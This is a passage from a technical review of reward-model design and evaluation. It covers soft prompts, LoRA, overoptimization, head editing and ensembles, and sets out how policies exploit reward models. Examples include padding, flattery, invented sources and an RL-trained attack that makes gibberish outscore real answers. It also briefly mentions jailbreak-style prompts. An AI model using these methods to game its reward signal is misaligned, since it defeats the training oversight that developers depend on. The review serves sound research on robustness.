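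Krippendorff's α measures how well the judge's ratings agree with the human ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. The soft prompt gave a higher α than a short standard rubric alone in all 12 combinations of backbone and quality. For the smallest Qwen model, α on bias rose from −0.76 to 0.75. With soft prompts, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with the human raters better than two commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, did with the standard rubric. The soft-prompt figures are somewhat inflated, because Janusko and colleagues tried two ways of initializing the vectors and, for each combination, reported whichever scored better on the test set.

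An α far below zero also means that the starting point was very poor. With the standard rubric, the Qwen judges gave mostly 1s and 2s for bias and toxicity. The larger Llama model partly inverted the toxicity scale, so reversing its ratings raises α from −0.54 to 0.39. Without any training, giving the judges the longer guideline written for the human annotators raised α for toxicity to 0.76 for the larger Qwen model and 0.64 for the larger Llama model. On bias and personalization, the guideline helped some models and hurt others. Soft prompts with the short rubric still did better than the guideline, but for the larger Llama model's toxicity ratings, the guideline alone achieved about nine tenths of the soft prompt's improvement (an α of 0.64, compared with an average of 0.75 over three training runs).

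As a control, the researchers put 32 random, untrained vectors before the rubric. These sometimes improved the worst baselines, perhaps just by disturbing a model that kept giving the same rating. Trained vectors did better in nearly every case, so most of the gain comes from training. The exception was the smallest Llama model on bias when training started from random values. Results for that model also varied most between training runs, with a standard deviation in α of up to 0.09, compared with at most 0.015 for the larger Qwen model.

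In another experiment, Janusko and colleagues removed the rubric, leaving the trained vectors as the only description of the task. The larger Qwen model did slightly better without the rubric, but they also changed how they extracted the ratings, which may explain the difference. The larger Llama model's α for toxicity fell from 0.75 to 0.58. The researchers conclude that soft prompts work largely by adjusting how the model maps what it already represents onto the rating scale. This fits Genewein and colleagues' account that a prompt selects a task the network has already learned, but the experiments do not rule out that the vectors also add new information.

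The toxicity prompts partly transferred to ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements with human toxicity ratings. In a test on 940 of these statements, the prompts improved agreement for all four backbones without further training. The best α was 0.62, for the larger Qwen model, and the larger Llama model reached 0.41. ToxiGen differs from shop conversations in subject and format, but its statements were not selected for being overrated by these judges.

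Higher agreement with human ratings does not necessarily make a judge safer to optimize against, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. A soft prompt that raised every rating by one point could greatly increase α without changing which answer is chosen, whereas correcting an inverted scale would change the choice. A judge with five possible ratings also produces many ties, so best-of-100 would often choose at random among the top-rated answers. Averaging the five ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each, would break most ties, but Janusko and colleagues did not test this or compare soft prompts with LoRA or adapters. No published experiment appears to have optimized a policy against a soft-prompted text judge.

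### Frozen backbones with little and much data

Yang and colleagues compared a frozen and a trained backbone at three dataset sizes, using training data from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference comparisons. They measured accuracy on unseen comparisons from the same collection and on two other datasets: HHH Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human preferences between chatbot answers.

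| Training comparisons | What training changes | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Head only | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Head and backbone | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Both, with text-generation loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Head only | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Head and backbone | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Both, with text-generation loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
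| 400,000 | Head only | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Head and backbone | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Both, with text-generation loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The table seems to compare an unchanged backbone with one updated with LoRA, so "head and backbone" does not mean full fine-tuning here. The paper lists LoRA of rank 32 for its main experiments and gives no other method for the run with 8,000 comparisons.

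With 8,000 comparisons, training only the head gave lower accuracy on Unified-Feedback but higher accuracy on HHH Alignment. Yang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described. The evidence for this is weak. The two methods were level on MT-Bench, and training only the head led by 3.7 points on HHH Alignment, which has so few comparisons (about 200) that chance alone can shift a score by about three points.

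With 40,000 comparisons, the trained backbone beat the head alone on all three tests, and with 400,000 its lead on Unified-Feedback grew to 8.3 points. Fifty times as much data raised the head's accuracy on that test by only 1.6 points, as expected if the final vector lacks some of the information that preferences depend on. Adding the text-generation loss that protects the backbone's features gave the highest accuracy in the table at every data size and on every test. Preserving the features seems to help, but freezing them entirely is too restrictive with a moderate amount of data or more.

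Even a linear head can need more data than the preferences require. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, studied a linear reward on fixed features when only k of the d features affect the true reward. Without using this fact, the best achievable squared error is proportional to d/n, where n is the number of comparisons. An estimator that uses it can reach

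k · log(d/k) / n

up to constant factors. For d = 4,096 and k = 50, the numerator falls from 4,096 to about 220, so a given error takes roughly one nineteenth as many comparisons. Finding the best set of k features exactly is impractical, but penalizing the sum of the absolute weights comes close to this rate under certain conditions on the data. Yao and colleagues also report higher accuracy on preference data for language models.

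Their measure of error averages over the pairs in the training data. If the two answers in each pair always have the same value for some feature, a wrong weight on that feature adds nothing to the error. A policy that can change the feature could still exploit the wrong weight, as in the earlier example where x₂ was always zero during training. A penalty on the weights helps in that example because it keeps the weight on x₂ at zero, so the policy gains nothing by raising x₂. But if the feature matters to people, a zero weight leaves out something the reward model should include.

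Yang and colleagues also optimized against their reward models, using best-of-n with up to 405 samples and PPO without a KL penalty. They trained the proxies for this test on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model, again with rank-32 LoRA according to their settings. Several of the ordinary LoRA proxies led to overoptimization. Under best-of-n, some gold scores levelled off or fell beyond a KL divergence of about 4 nats, and under PPO they began to fall early in training. With 7-billion-parameter proxies, best-of-n reached a gold score of about 0.5 for the ordinary proxy and about 1.5 for the one trained with the text-generation loss.

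LoRA by itself therefore did not prevent exploitation. Both proxies used it, so the difference between them came from the added loss, not the number of trained parameters. The paper's discussion of these runs omits the frozen head, so that head's exploitability remains unknown.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Direct comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning on a reward-model benchmark are hard to find. Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of model on RewardBench, a widely used set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning, but the models differed in backbone and training data. Their best LoRA model, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral backbone, averaged 79.5. Their fully fine-tuned model scored 87.0, with a newer 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone and a larger training set.

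Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison on a related task, classifying users' prompts as safe or unsafe, in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained an encoder, which processes the prompt in both directions, and a decoder, which processes it from left to right as chatbots do, each with 400 million parameters. LoRA of rank 16 trained 8.1 million parameters in each network, about a fiftieth as many as full fine-tuning. They repeated the training with 15 random seeds for most settings and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and on unsafe prompts.

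With learning rates taken from earlier work, full fine-tuning scored 2.1 points higher than LoRA on the encoder and about 2.7 points higher on the decoder. Alderete and colleagues then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder. Both methods did best at a quarter of their original rate. Using the original rate instead lowered LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. At five times the original rate, LoRA dropped to 68%, while full fine-tuning still reached 83%. When they repeated the comparison with the selected rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, which counts as equivalent under the two-point margin they had fixed in advance.

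They did not run this search on the decoder, which is closer in design to most reward models. Still, a gap of two or three points between a LoRA reward model and a fully fine-tuned one may come from a poorly chosen learning rate. In earlier studies that Alderete and colleagues review, full fine-tuning was ahead by 0.7 to 2 points on average.

Both methods did much worse on unfamiliar prompts. On WildJailbreak, which includes harmful requests rewritten to get past safety filters, the encoder scored 64% with LoRA and 70% with full fine-tuning, where guessing gives 50%. A model with 8 billion parameters, asked for a verdict without fine-tuning, scored 78%. On harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the encoder wrongly flagged 38% with LoRA and 27% with full fine-tuning, compared with under 3% for the larger model. Yet on the ordinary test set, both versions of the encoder had beaten the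 larger model by more than five points. These figures come from runs with the original learning rates, so they may exaggerate the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The difference between the encoder and the larger model is probably too big to be explained by learning rates, though the larger model's size and different pretraining may also have helped it.

The training target mattered more than the number of parameters changed. When the LoRA decoder also learned to write a one-sentence reason after each verdict, its balanced accuracy rose from 78.7% to 82.7%, level with full fine-tuning on the same target. The share of harmless prompts it wrongly flagged fell from 66% to 29%. Replacing the reason with a fixed sentence of the same length brought no improvement. Because the reason comes after the verdict, it cannot influence the verdict at test time, so the benefit must come from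 training.

Trained networks can also differ internally when their accuracy is equal. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared LoRA ranks from 1 to 64 on RoBERTa, an older language model. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 86.8% to 87.4% across the ranks and 87.5% with full fine-tuning. But Alderete and colleagues note in their review that LoRA added strong new directions to the weight matrices, nearly perpendicular to the pretrained ones. Similarly, two reward models could agree on ordinary test pairs but overrate different unusual answers.

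### Whether accuracy predicts the result of optimization

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with ten reward models built on the same backbone, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They flipped a different number of training labels for each model. Each model served in turn as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of gold model and proxy. For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench data. They also measured the gain in gold score from optimizing against the proxy, divided by the gain from optimizing against the gold model directly.

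Accuracy and this relative gain had a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 means an identical ordering. Accuracy explained about 57% of the variance in the gain under best-of-n and 41% under PPO. Higher accuracy tended to bring better results, but proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different ones.

Wen and colleagues also calculated what accuracy would imply in the noise model described earlier, where the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise. Their relation simplifies to

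gold gain per point of proxy gain = sin²(π(a − ½))

where a is the accuracy. This gives the earlier value of one half at 75% accuracy, and about nine tenths at 90%. In this model the gold score never falls as optimization continues, however low the accuracy, as long as it is above one half. Some of the real proxies behaved this way. When the model trained on unflipped labels served as gold, gold scores hardly fell under best-of-n. When a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped served as gold, they fell for nearly all proxies, including ones with accuracy similar to that in the first case. The noise model leaves out whatever caused this decline.

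The choice of test pairs affected how well accuracy predicted the outcome. For best-of-n, the most informative pairs contained a middling answer and a poor one. For PPO, they contained a very good answer and a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further toward high-scoring answers. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, predicted the outcome poorly. Its usual measure, expected calibration error, had a rank correlation with the outcome of only 0.17 under best-of-n and 0.06 under PPO.

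Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, studied 14 publicly available reward models that differed in much more than their labels. They used mathematics problems, where the correctness of the final answer can replace the gold model. For each reward model they ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024, or 5.9 nats, fitted curves to the proxy and true scores, and calculated

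γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true-score curve)

A γ of zero means that the proxy score rose exactly as much as true quality. Measuring γ took more than 500,000 model runs for each reward model, so the researchers looked for an accuracy test that would predict it with less computation. They tried 16 designs, which differed in how they chose correct and incorrect solutions. The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that accuracy accounts for, for six of these designs and one of the two policies tested.

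| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before preference training | 0.03 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before preference training | 0.18 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restyled versions of one GPT-4o solution | 0.21 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
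| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

In the designs with several solutions, a reward model passes an item only if it scores every correct solution above every incorrect one. The first row shows the design RewardBench uses for mathematics. Its human solutions averaged 219 tokens and skipped steps, while the incorrect solutions were usually much longer, so a reward model could pass by preferring short solutions. Rewriting the human solutions step by step raised their average length to 407 tokens and made this shortcut less useful. Taking incorrect solutions from many models helped further, since a reward model then has to reject many kinds of mistake.

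A low γ was also associated with better results in separate best-of-64 and PPO runs. But the test that best predicts γ may not be the best predictor of PPO results. One design had an r² of nearly 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO performance, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO performance. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against designing a benchmark only to match γ, which depends on the optimization method.

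The two studies disagree less than their figures suggest. Wen and colleagues compared reward models with the same backbone and training recipe, where higher accuracy usually meant fewer errors of the same kind. Kim and colleagues compared models with different backbones, training data and designs, which could pass the same test for different reasons. Neither study varied which parameters were trained, so neither shows how well accuracy would rank soft prompts, frozen backbones and full fine-tuning by exploitability.

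Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, strongly predicted best-of-n results across 113 reward models, but reinforcement learning results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark answers may differ greatly from the ones the policy produces. It also found that a reward model that gives answers nearly equal scores provides a weak training signal, even if it orders them correctly. The untuned Qwen judges that gave mostly 1s and 2s would have this problem.

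Taking the test answers from the policy's own model doesn't reliably solve the first problem. When Wen and colleagues did this, the rank correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built to predict a language model's performance after reinforcement learning. It combines a large set of human preferences with problems whose answers a program can check.

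As the earlier examples of rare errors showed, accuracy on random pairs also says little about the answers that optimization selects. *Whether or Where?* (2026) instead estimates E(u), the average true quality of answers at each score rank u. Since the winner's rank has the density n·u^(n−1), the expected true quality under best-of-n is

∫ E(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

If E(u) drops near u = 1, a large enough n will lower true quality even when overall accuracy is high. The paper uses the estimate of E(u) to decide when further sampling becomes risky. E(u) depends only on the order of the scores, so shifting or stretching a judge's rating scale does not change it. Estimating it near u = 1 requires true judgements of the highest-scoring answers, which a random sample rarely includes.

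## Tests on answers built to mislead the reward model

Ordinary test pairs rarely contain the answers that optimization would select, so researchers also write some of those answers themselves, for example by padding a wrong answer or adding invented sources to it. They then check whether the reward model still scores the correct answer higher. These tests are harder than tests on random held-out pairs, and neither kind of test needs a policy.

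### Prompt-tuned classifiers on adversarial text

Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts performed better than full fine-tuning on test data from a new domain. Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, examined whether this robustness extends to text altered to cause mistakes. They trained soft prompts of 100 vectors for two small language models, RoBERTa and T5. A prompt trained on one dataset usually worked well on other datasets for the same task, even when the texts came from a different source. They then tested the prompts on AdvGLUE, a benchmark of ordinary test sentences altered with typos, synonyms or distracting additions that preserve their meaning. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

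| Task | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, altered | T5, ordinary | T5, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions mean the same? | 87.1 | 37.2 | 88.7 | 59.2 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 90.4 | 45.1 | 92.4 | 60.1 |
| Is a film review positive? | 98.7 | 45.3 | 94.0 | 45.4 |

Guessing gives about 50% on the last two tasks. On the first, T5 did no better than always giving the more common answer, which would score 59%. Holding up well on a new domain therefore did not predict performance on adversarial text. Ackermann and Ohmer did not run fully fine-tuned models on the altered sentences, so the drops may not be specific to soft prompts. They found a possible cause in the backbones. In T5, the neurons that best predicted the right answer on ordinary text were also among the best on altered text, but in RoBERTa they were not. Since such neurons probably form during pretraining,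 robustness may depend more on the choice of backbone than on the prompt.

Newer work on adapters and LoRA has also mostly used classifiers. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) trained adapters and LoRA on clean text and tested them on sentences with swapped words. Accuracy fell sharply as the training set shrank, in some cases by more than 50% with fewer than 1,000 examples. Their remedy is adversarial training, which repeatedly finds the small change to an input's embeddings that most increases the loss and trains on the changed input. It helped parameter-efficient methods more than full fine-tuning. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to LoRA in a model that processes images and text.

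Whether LoRA is more robust than full fine-tuning depends on the test. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which LoRA handled noisy and adversarial text better. In the safety-classification experiments of Alderete and colleagues, changing whitespace and quotation marks hardly affected the gap between the two methods on the encoder. Putting the prompts in capital letters widened full fine-tuning's lead on the encoder by 4.2 points, but on the decoder it moved LoRA from 2.8 points behind to 2.9 points ahead.

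### Editing the reward head

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) introduced RewardHackBench, an adversarial test built specifically for reward models. It has 1,203 pairs of correct and flawed answers, covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and correct answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each correct answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The flaws include invented court cases, missing parts of a legal test and the removal of necessary caveats. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an older general-purpose benchmark.

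The researchers tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on 967 of the pairs. The models' average accuracy in giving the correct answer the higher score ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, but accuracy varied far more between individual patterns. When the flawed answer lacked necessary caveats, a 3-billion-parameter model from the series that Yang and colleagues developed was right only 21% of the time. When the flawed answer cited invented sources, the smallest model was right 34% of the time and the largest 98%. Larger models were not always more accurate overall, as the 20-billion-parameter model had a lower average than one with 3 billion.

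HARVE is a way to repair such weaknesses by editing the reward head without any training. For each reward model, Liu and colleagues picked the three or four legal patterns on which it did worst in the training pairs. The edit then has four steps:

1. For each pattern, take its roughly 20 training pairs and keep those in which the flawed answer has the higher score. On average about nine remain.
2. In each remaining pair, subtract the correct answer's final vector from the flawed answer's. Average these differences and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction v for the pattern.
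3. Find perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace as the three or four directions. With these as the columns of a matrix U, the matrix P = UUᵀ projects any vector onto that subspace.
4. Replace the reward head w with w − αPw, where α sets the strength of the edit.

At α = 1, moving the final vector within this subspace no longer changes the score.

As an example with one direction, suppose the final vector has only two entries, one for sound reasoning and one for confident tone, and the reward head is w = (1, 2). In one training pair, the flawed answer's vector minus the correct answer's is (−2, 5). The flawed answer has worse reasoning but a more confident tone, and it scores higher by 1 × (−2) + 2 × 5 = 8. In a second pair, the difference is (−4, 3) and the flawed answer scores 2 higher. In a third, the difference is (−5, 1) and it scores 3 lower, so step 1 drops that pair.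 The average of the first two differences is (−3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (−0.6, 0.8). Because w · v = −0.6 + 1.6 = 1, the projection Pw is also (−0.6, 0.8).

| Strength α | Edited head | Flawed answer's lead, first pair | Flawed answer's lead, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | (1.6, 1.2) | 2.8 | −2.8 |
| 1.75 | (2.05, 0.6) | −1.1 | −6.4 |
| 3 | (2.8, −0.4) | −7.6 | −12.4 |

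At α = 1, the average difference no longer affects the score, but the first pair is still in the wrong order because its shift toward confident tone is larger than average. Raising α to 1.75 corrects both pairs. At α = 3, the weight on confident tone is negative, so the edited head gives the more hesitant of two equally sound answers a higher score.

Liu and colleagues selected strengths from 1.1 to 2.5 for the eight models. Because all are above 1, the edits penalize the targeted directions instead of only removing their effect on the score. At 2.5, each point that the original head awarded along these directions becomes a deduction of 1.5 points. A policy could then raise its score by moving the opposite way, for example by adding unnecessary caveats.

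On the targeted patterns, Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 percentage points over the unedited models and 13.7 over the stronger of two fine-tuning baselines. Their figures for the individual models give larger averages, 24.0 and 16.6. They also write that all eight models improved on the untargeted patterns, but according to their figures, three declined by 0.4, 1.6 and 1.9 points.

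They also tested the edited models on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark in which style and correctness conflict. The average score rose for seven of the eight models, most of all for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, from 44.4% to 65.1%. Several models got clearly worse in particular domains:

| Reward model | RM-Bench domain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 3 billion | Mathematics | 36.2 | 28.9 |
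| Skywork, 0.6 billion | Code | 44.2 | 37.1 |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | Safety questions that deserve an answer | 44.6 | 39.1 |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | Chat | 24.3 | 19.9 |

Liu and colleagues chose each model's edit strength partly by its effect on RM-Bench, so the RM-Bench gains may be slightly optimistic.

Both fine-tuning baselines applied rank-16 LoRA to all linear layers of the backbone and froze the reward head, so the comparison is between two small interventions in different parts of the network. The baselines were trained on 157 RewardHackBench pairs mixed with three or five times as many general preference pairs, for about 120 or 180 updates. Their learning rate was a tenth of the one that worked best for LoRA in Alderete and colleagues' encoder experiments, although the models and tasks differ. For six of the eight reward models, the baselines changed the RM-Bench average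 by less than one point. Better-tuned LoRA training might have narrowed the gap.

GPT-5-mini wrote the flawed legal answers in both the training and test pairs, so HARVE's directions may partly capture traces of GPT-5-mini's rewriting instead of the flaws. The gains on RM-Bench suggest that these traces don't fully explain HARVE's results. Liu and colleagues did not optimize any policy against an edited model.

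Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that this kind of edit reduces only some biases. They remove a direction from the final vector h instead of from the reward head, but for a linear head the two are equivalent at full strength, because w · (h − Ph) = (w − Pw) · h. In five reward models, removing one or a few directions reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers, without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. The method worked poorly on flattery and on sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. They suggest that such biases are entangled with real signs of quality, so removing one direction may redirect the bias instead of eliminating it.

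Their tests also revealed overcorrection. An older reward model scored verbose answers higher, but several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this preference, penalized verbosity. Lengthening a correct answer to a math problem made these newer models more likely to score it below a wrong one.

Three of the researchers behind HARVE later helped develop a more automatic version, *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026). *BiasReducer* prepares a set of edits for attributes such as length, confidence and flattery. For each new dataset, it measures which attributes influence the scores most and chooses edits accordingly, without needing to know which answers people preferred. It models the changes common to all rewritten answers separately to keep traces of the rewriting out of the edits. Across five reward models, combining several edits raised accuracy by 8.3 points on the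 hard part of RM-Bench and by 18.0 points on a set of human comparisons in which style conflicts with preference.

They also used one edited reward model for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. A separate language model judged the resulting answers less wordy and less flattering than those produced with the original reward model, and similar in quality. This is better evidence than accuracy on prepared pairs, but the edits addressed wordiness and flattery, among other attributes, so it is weaker evidence about exploits that nobody had listed.

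### Steering a frozen model with a few examples

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that leaves all the model's weights unchanged. It uses up to 130 labelled examples, each phrased as a question about whether an answer meets a given standard. The method runs the model on these examples and averages each attention head's output at the last token (attention heads are the parallel units that make up each attention step). It then searches for a subset of heads that suits the task. To score a new answer, the method replaces the outputs of these heads with their averages, asks the model whether the answer meets the standard, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

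The paper tests its method on PreferenceHack, a benchmark with three known exploits: extra length, list formatting and a positive tone. GPT-4o-mini added one of these to the wrong answer in each pair. Some pairs are text only, and others contain a correct and an incorrect description of an image. For each exploit and type of pair, the method uses 80 examples, and the test uses 920 other pairs. The table shows how often two vision-language models, each with 7 billion parameters, chose the correct answer. When the models were used as plain judges, they were given no examples.

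| Exploit | Qwen, plain judge | Qwen, steered | LLaVA, plain judge | LLaVA, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, text | 1.4 | 78.4 | 14.5 | 49.2 |
| Lists, text | 41.6 | 68.3 | 44.9 | 79.9 |
| Positive tone, text | 88.7 | 96.7 | 59.2 | 90.1 |
| Length, image | 18.8 | 84.3 | 28.3 | 65.7 |
| Lists, image | 48.3 | 75.5 | 51.2 | 83.5 |
| Positive tone, image | 82.2 | 91.8 | 54.8 | 85.3 |

Length was by far the most effective exploit. GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, chose the correct answer in only 3.9% of the text pairs with added length. Steering improved both open models in all six tests, although it brought LLaVA only to chance level on lengthened text. Putting eight examples in Qwen's prompt instead of steering it raised its score on lengthened text to only 8.7%. Another method that learns from attention heads reached 73.5%, so a large part of the improvement doesn't depend on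 this particular steering method.

These gains may partly reflect a new bias toward short answers. Only the wrong answers were lengthened, so a model that learned to choose the shorter answer would also do well on the length pairs. The test by Fein and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing the same wrong answer with both a concise and a verbose correct answer. The 80 examples also contain the same exploit as the test, so the results do not show whether steering against padding helps with other exploits, such as invented sources.

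The paper compares steering to LoRA only on RewardBench, where, with 130 examples, steering scored 77.2% and rank-16 LoRA scored 73.6%. It does not test LoRA on PreferenceHack or train a policy against either kind of reward model.

### Rewording the question or the answer

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changes the wording of existing RewardBench pairs in ways that should not affect which answer is better. Its 28 transformations include adding quotation marks, introducing typos, paraphrasing, and shortening variable names in code. If a reward model then ranks the answers differently, its ranking must depend on something other than their quality.

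Leading reward models often failed this test, and some fell below chance on certain transformations. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solutions put the final number in a box, while the incorrect ones put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, which shows that it had relied partly on the format. Among seven reward models that output a score directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

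As a remedy, Wu and colleagues train the reward model to give similar scores to an answer y and a paraphrase ỹ of it. For a training answer with human rating s, the loss becomes

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + λ · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

with λ = 10 in most of their experiments. The second term needs no human labels, because another language model writes the paraphrases. The change is to the loss and not to the set of trained parameters, so developers could also use it with LoRA or a soft prompt. The table compares the resulting model with one trained in the standard way on the same data.

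| RewardBench category | Standard, original | Standard, transformed | Consistent, original | Consistent, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Consistency training lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every category. On the transformed pairs, it raised accuracy in three categories and lowered it in safety. It helped against changes very different from paraphrasing, such as an instruction to ignore part of the text. Adding the paraphrases to the training data with their original ratings helped less.

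A reward model can be consistent and still overrate long answers. It can give a padded answer and an equally long paraphrase the same undeserved score, which makes the second term of the loss zero. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the two reward models by using each for best-of-64 sampling and for fine-tuning a policy on the selected answers. A language-model judge preferred the answers chosen with the consistent reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. This is encouraging, but best-of-64 corresponds to only about 3.2 nats, and they tested only one value of n, so quality might still fall under stronger optimization. The judge model also wrote the training paraphrases, so it and the consistent reward model may share preferences.

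### Why a fixed list of exploits is not enough

If a reward model fails one of these tests, a policy could exploit the same error, but passing rules out only the errors the test covers. Suppose padding earns an answer 5 undeserved points and flattery earns 4. A model repaired to stop rewarding padding gets a perfect result on a test of padded answers, but a policy trained against it can switch to flattery and still gain 4 points.

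The same holds for directions in the final vector. Let e be the difference between the reward head's weights and the best possible ones. A policy that can move the final vector a distance ρ in any direction can gain up to ρ‖e‖ in undeserved score, where ‖e‖ is the length of e. Suppose an edit removes the part of e that lies along a few known directions, and that part makes up 90% of e's squared length. A test built from those directions would find no error, but the policy could still gain √0.1 (about 32%) of the original maximum.

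The HARVE results of Liu and colleagues illustrate how unevenly repairs carry over to other exploits. Averaging the figures for individual models gives a gain of about 24 points on the targeted patterns but only 1 point on the others. However, two of the models improved by 17 and 18 points on pairs that included an answer to a different question from the one asked, although no such pairs were used to make the edit.

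*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed test with a search. The target was a reward model with 8 billion parameters that ranked first on RewardBench 2. It gave answers by GPT-5 an average score of 17.5 and random strings of tokens an average of −3.4. No random string outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt, so a test with random gibberish would have revealed no problem.

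They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find gibberish that the reward model scored highly. A fixed table replaced each token in the language model's output with another, turning its sentences into nonsense before the reward model scored them. At the start of training, about 1% of these strings outscored the GPT-5 answers. By the end, all 800 test strings did, with an average score of 43.8. The search needed only the reward model's scores, not its weights.

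In a second version of the attack, the strings scored about 7 on average when cut to 1,792 tokens but more than 30 at their full length of 2,048, so a test of shorter answers would have missed the problem. This attack had no KL penalty, and the substitution table made gibberish easy to produce. A normal policy starts with almost no chance of writing such strings, so ordinary training with a KL penalty would be unlikely to find these particular errors.

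## Optimization against several reward heads on one shared network

Several heads on one backbone make the cheapest kind of ensemble to run. Each head i has its own weights wᵢ and uses the same final vector:

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · h(x, y)

PPO or best-of-n then uses a combination of these scores.

Some researchers freeze the backbone and train only the heads. Others sum the heads' losses and train the backbone as well, as in the linear-layer ensemble of Zhang and colleagues. Joint training can add features that the pretrained network lacked, but in both cases the trained heads differ only in how they weight the same features.

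### Disagreement and error

An ensemble can protect a policy only if its members disagree about the answers they overrate. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested how well disagreement tracks error in models that compare summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. These ensemble members could differ more than heads on a shared backbone can, because each was a full copy of the same pretrained language model with a randomly initialized head, and all of its parameters were trained on a random half of the comparisons.

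The ensemble's combined predictions were well calibrated. To measure its errors more exactly, Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on all the human data and treated that model's probabilities as the truth. They trained new ensembles on labels drawn from these probabilities, then compared the members' disagreement on each pair with the ensemble's error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and reached 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for at most 13% of the variation in error. Using disagreement to choose which pairs people should label worked no better than choosing at random.

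Gleave and Irving suspect that ensemble members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model remain too similar. Heads on one backbone share even more, so their disagreement might be less informative. But this experiment did not optimize a policy. The correlation covers all test pairs, whereas optimization depends on the few answers with the highest scores, where disagreement could be a better or worse guide.

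### Three heads and the minimum score

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) ran the proxy-and-gold experiment with three linear heads. The policy and the proxy were OPT language models with 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model was an OPT model with 6.7 billion. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for simulating training from human feedback, and the preference data contained 25% label noise. They trained the backbone together with the heads and used the lowest of the three scores as the policy's reward. They ran PPO for 15 epochs and averaged the results over three random seeds.

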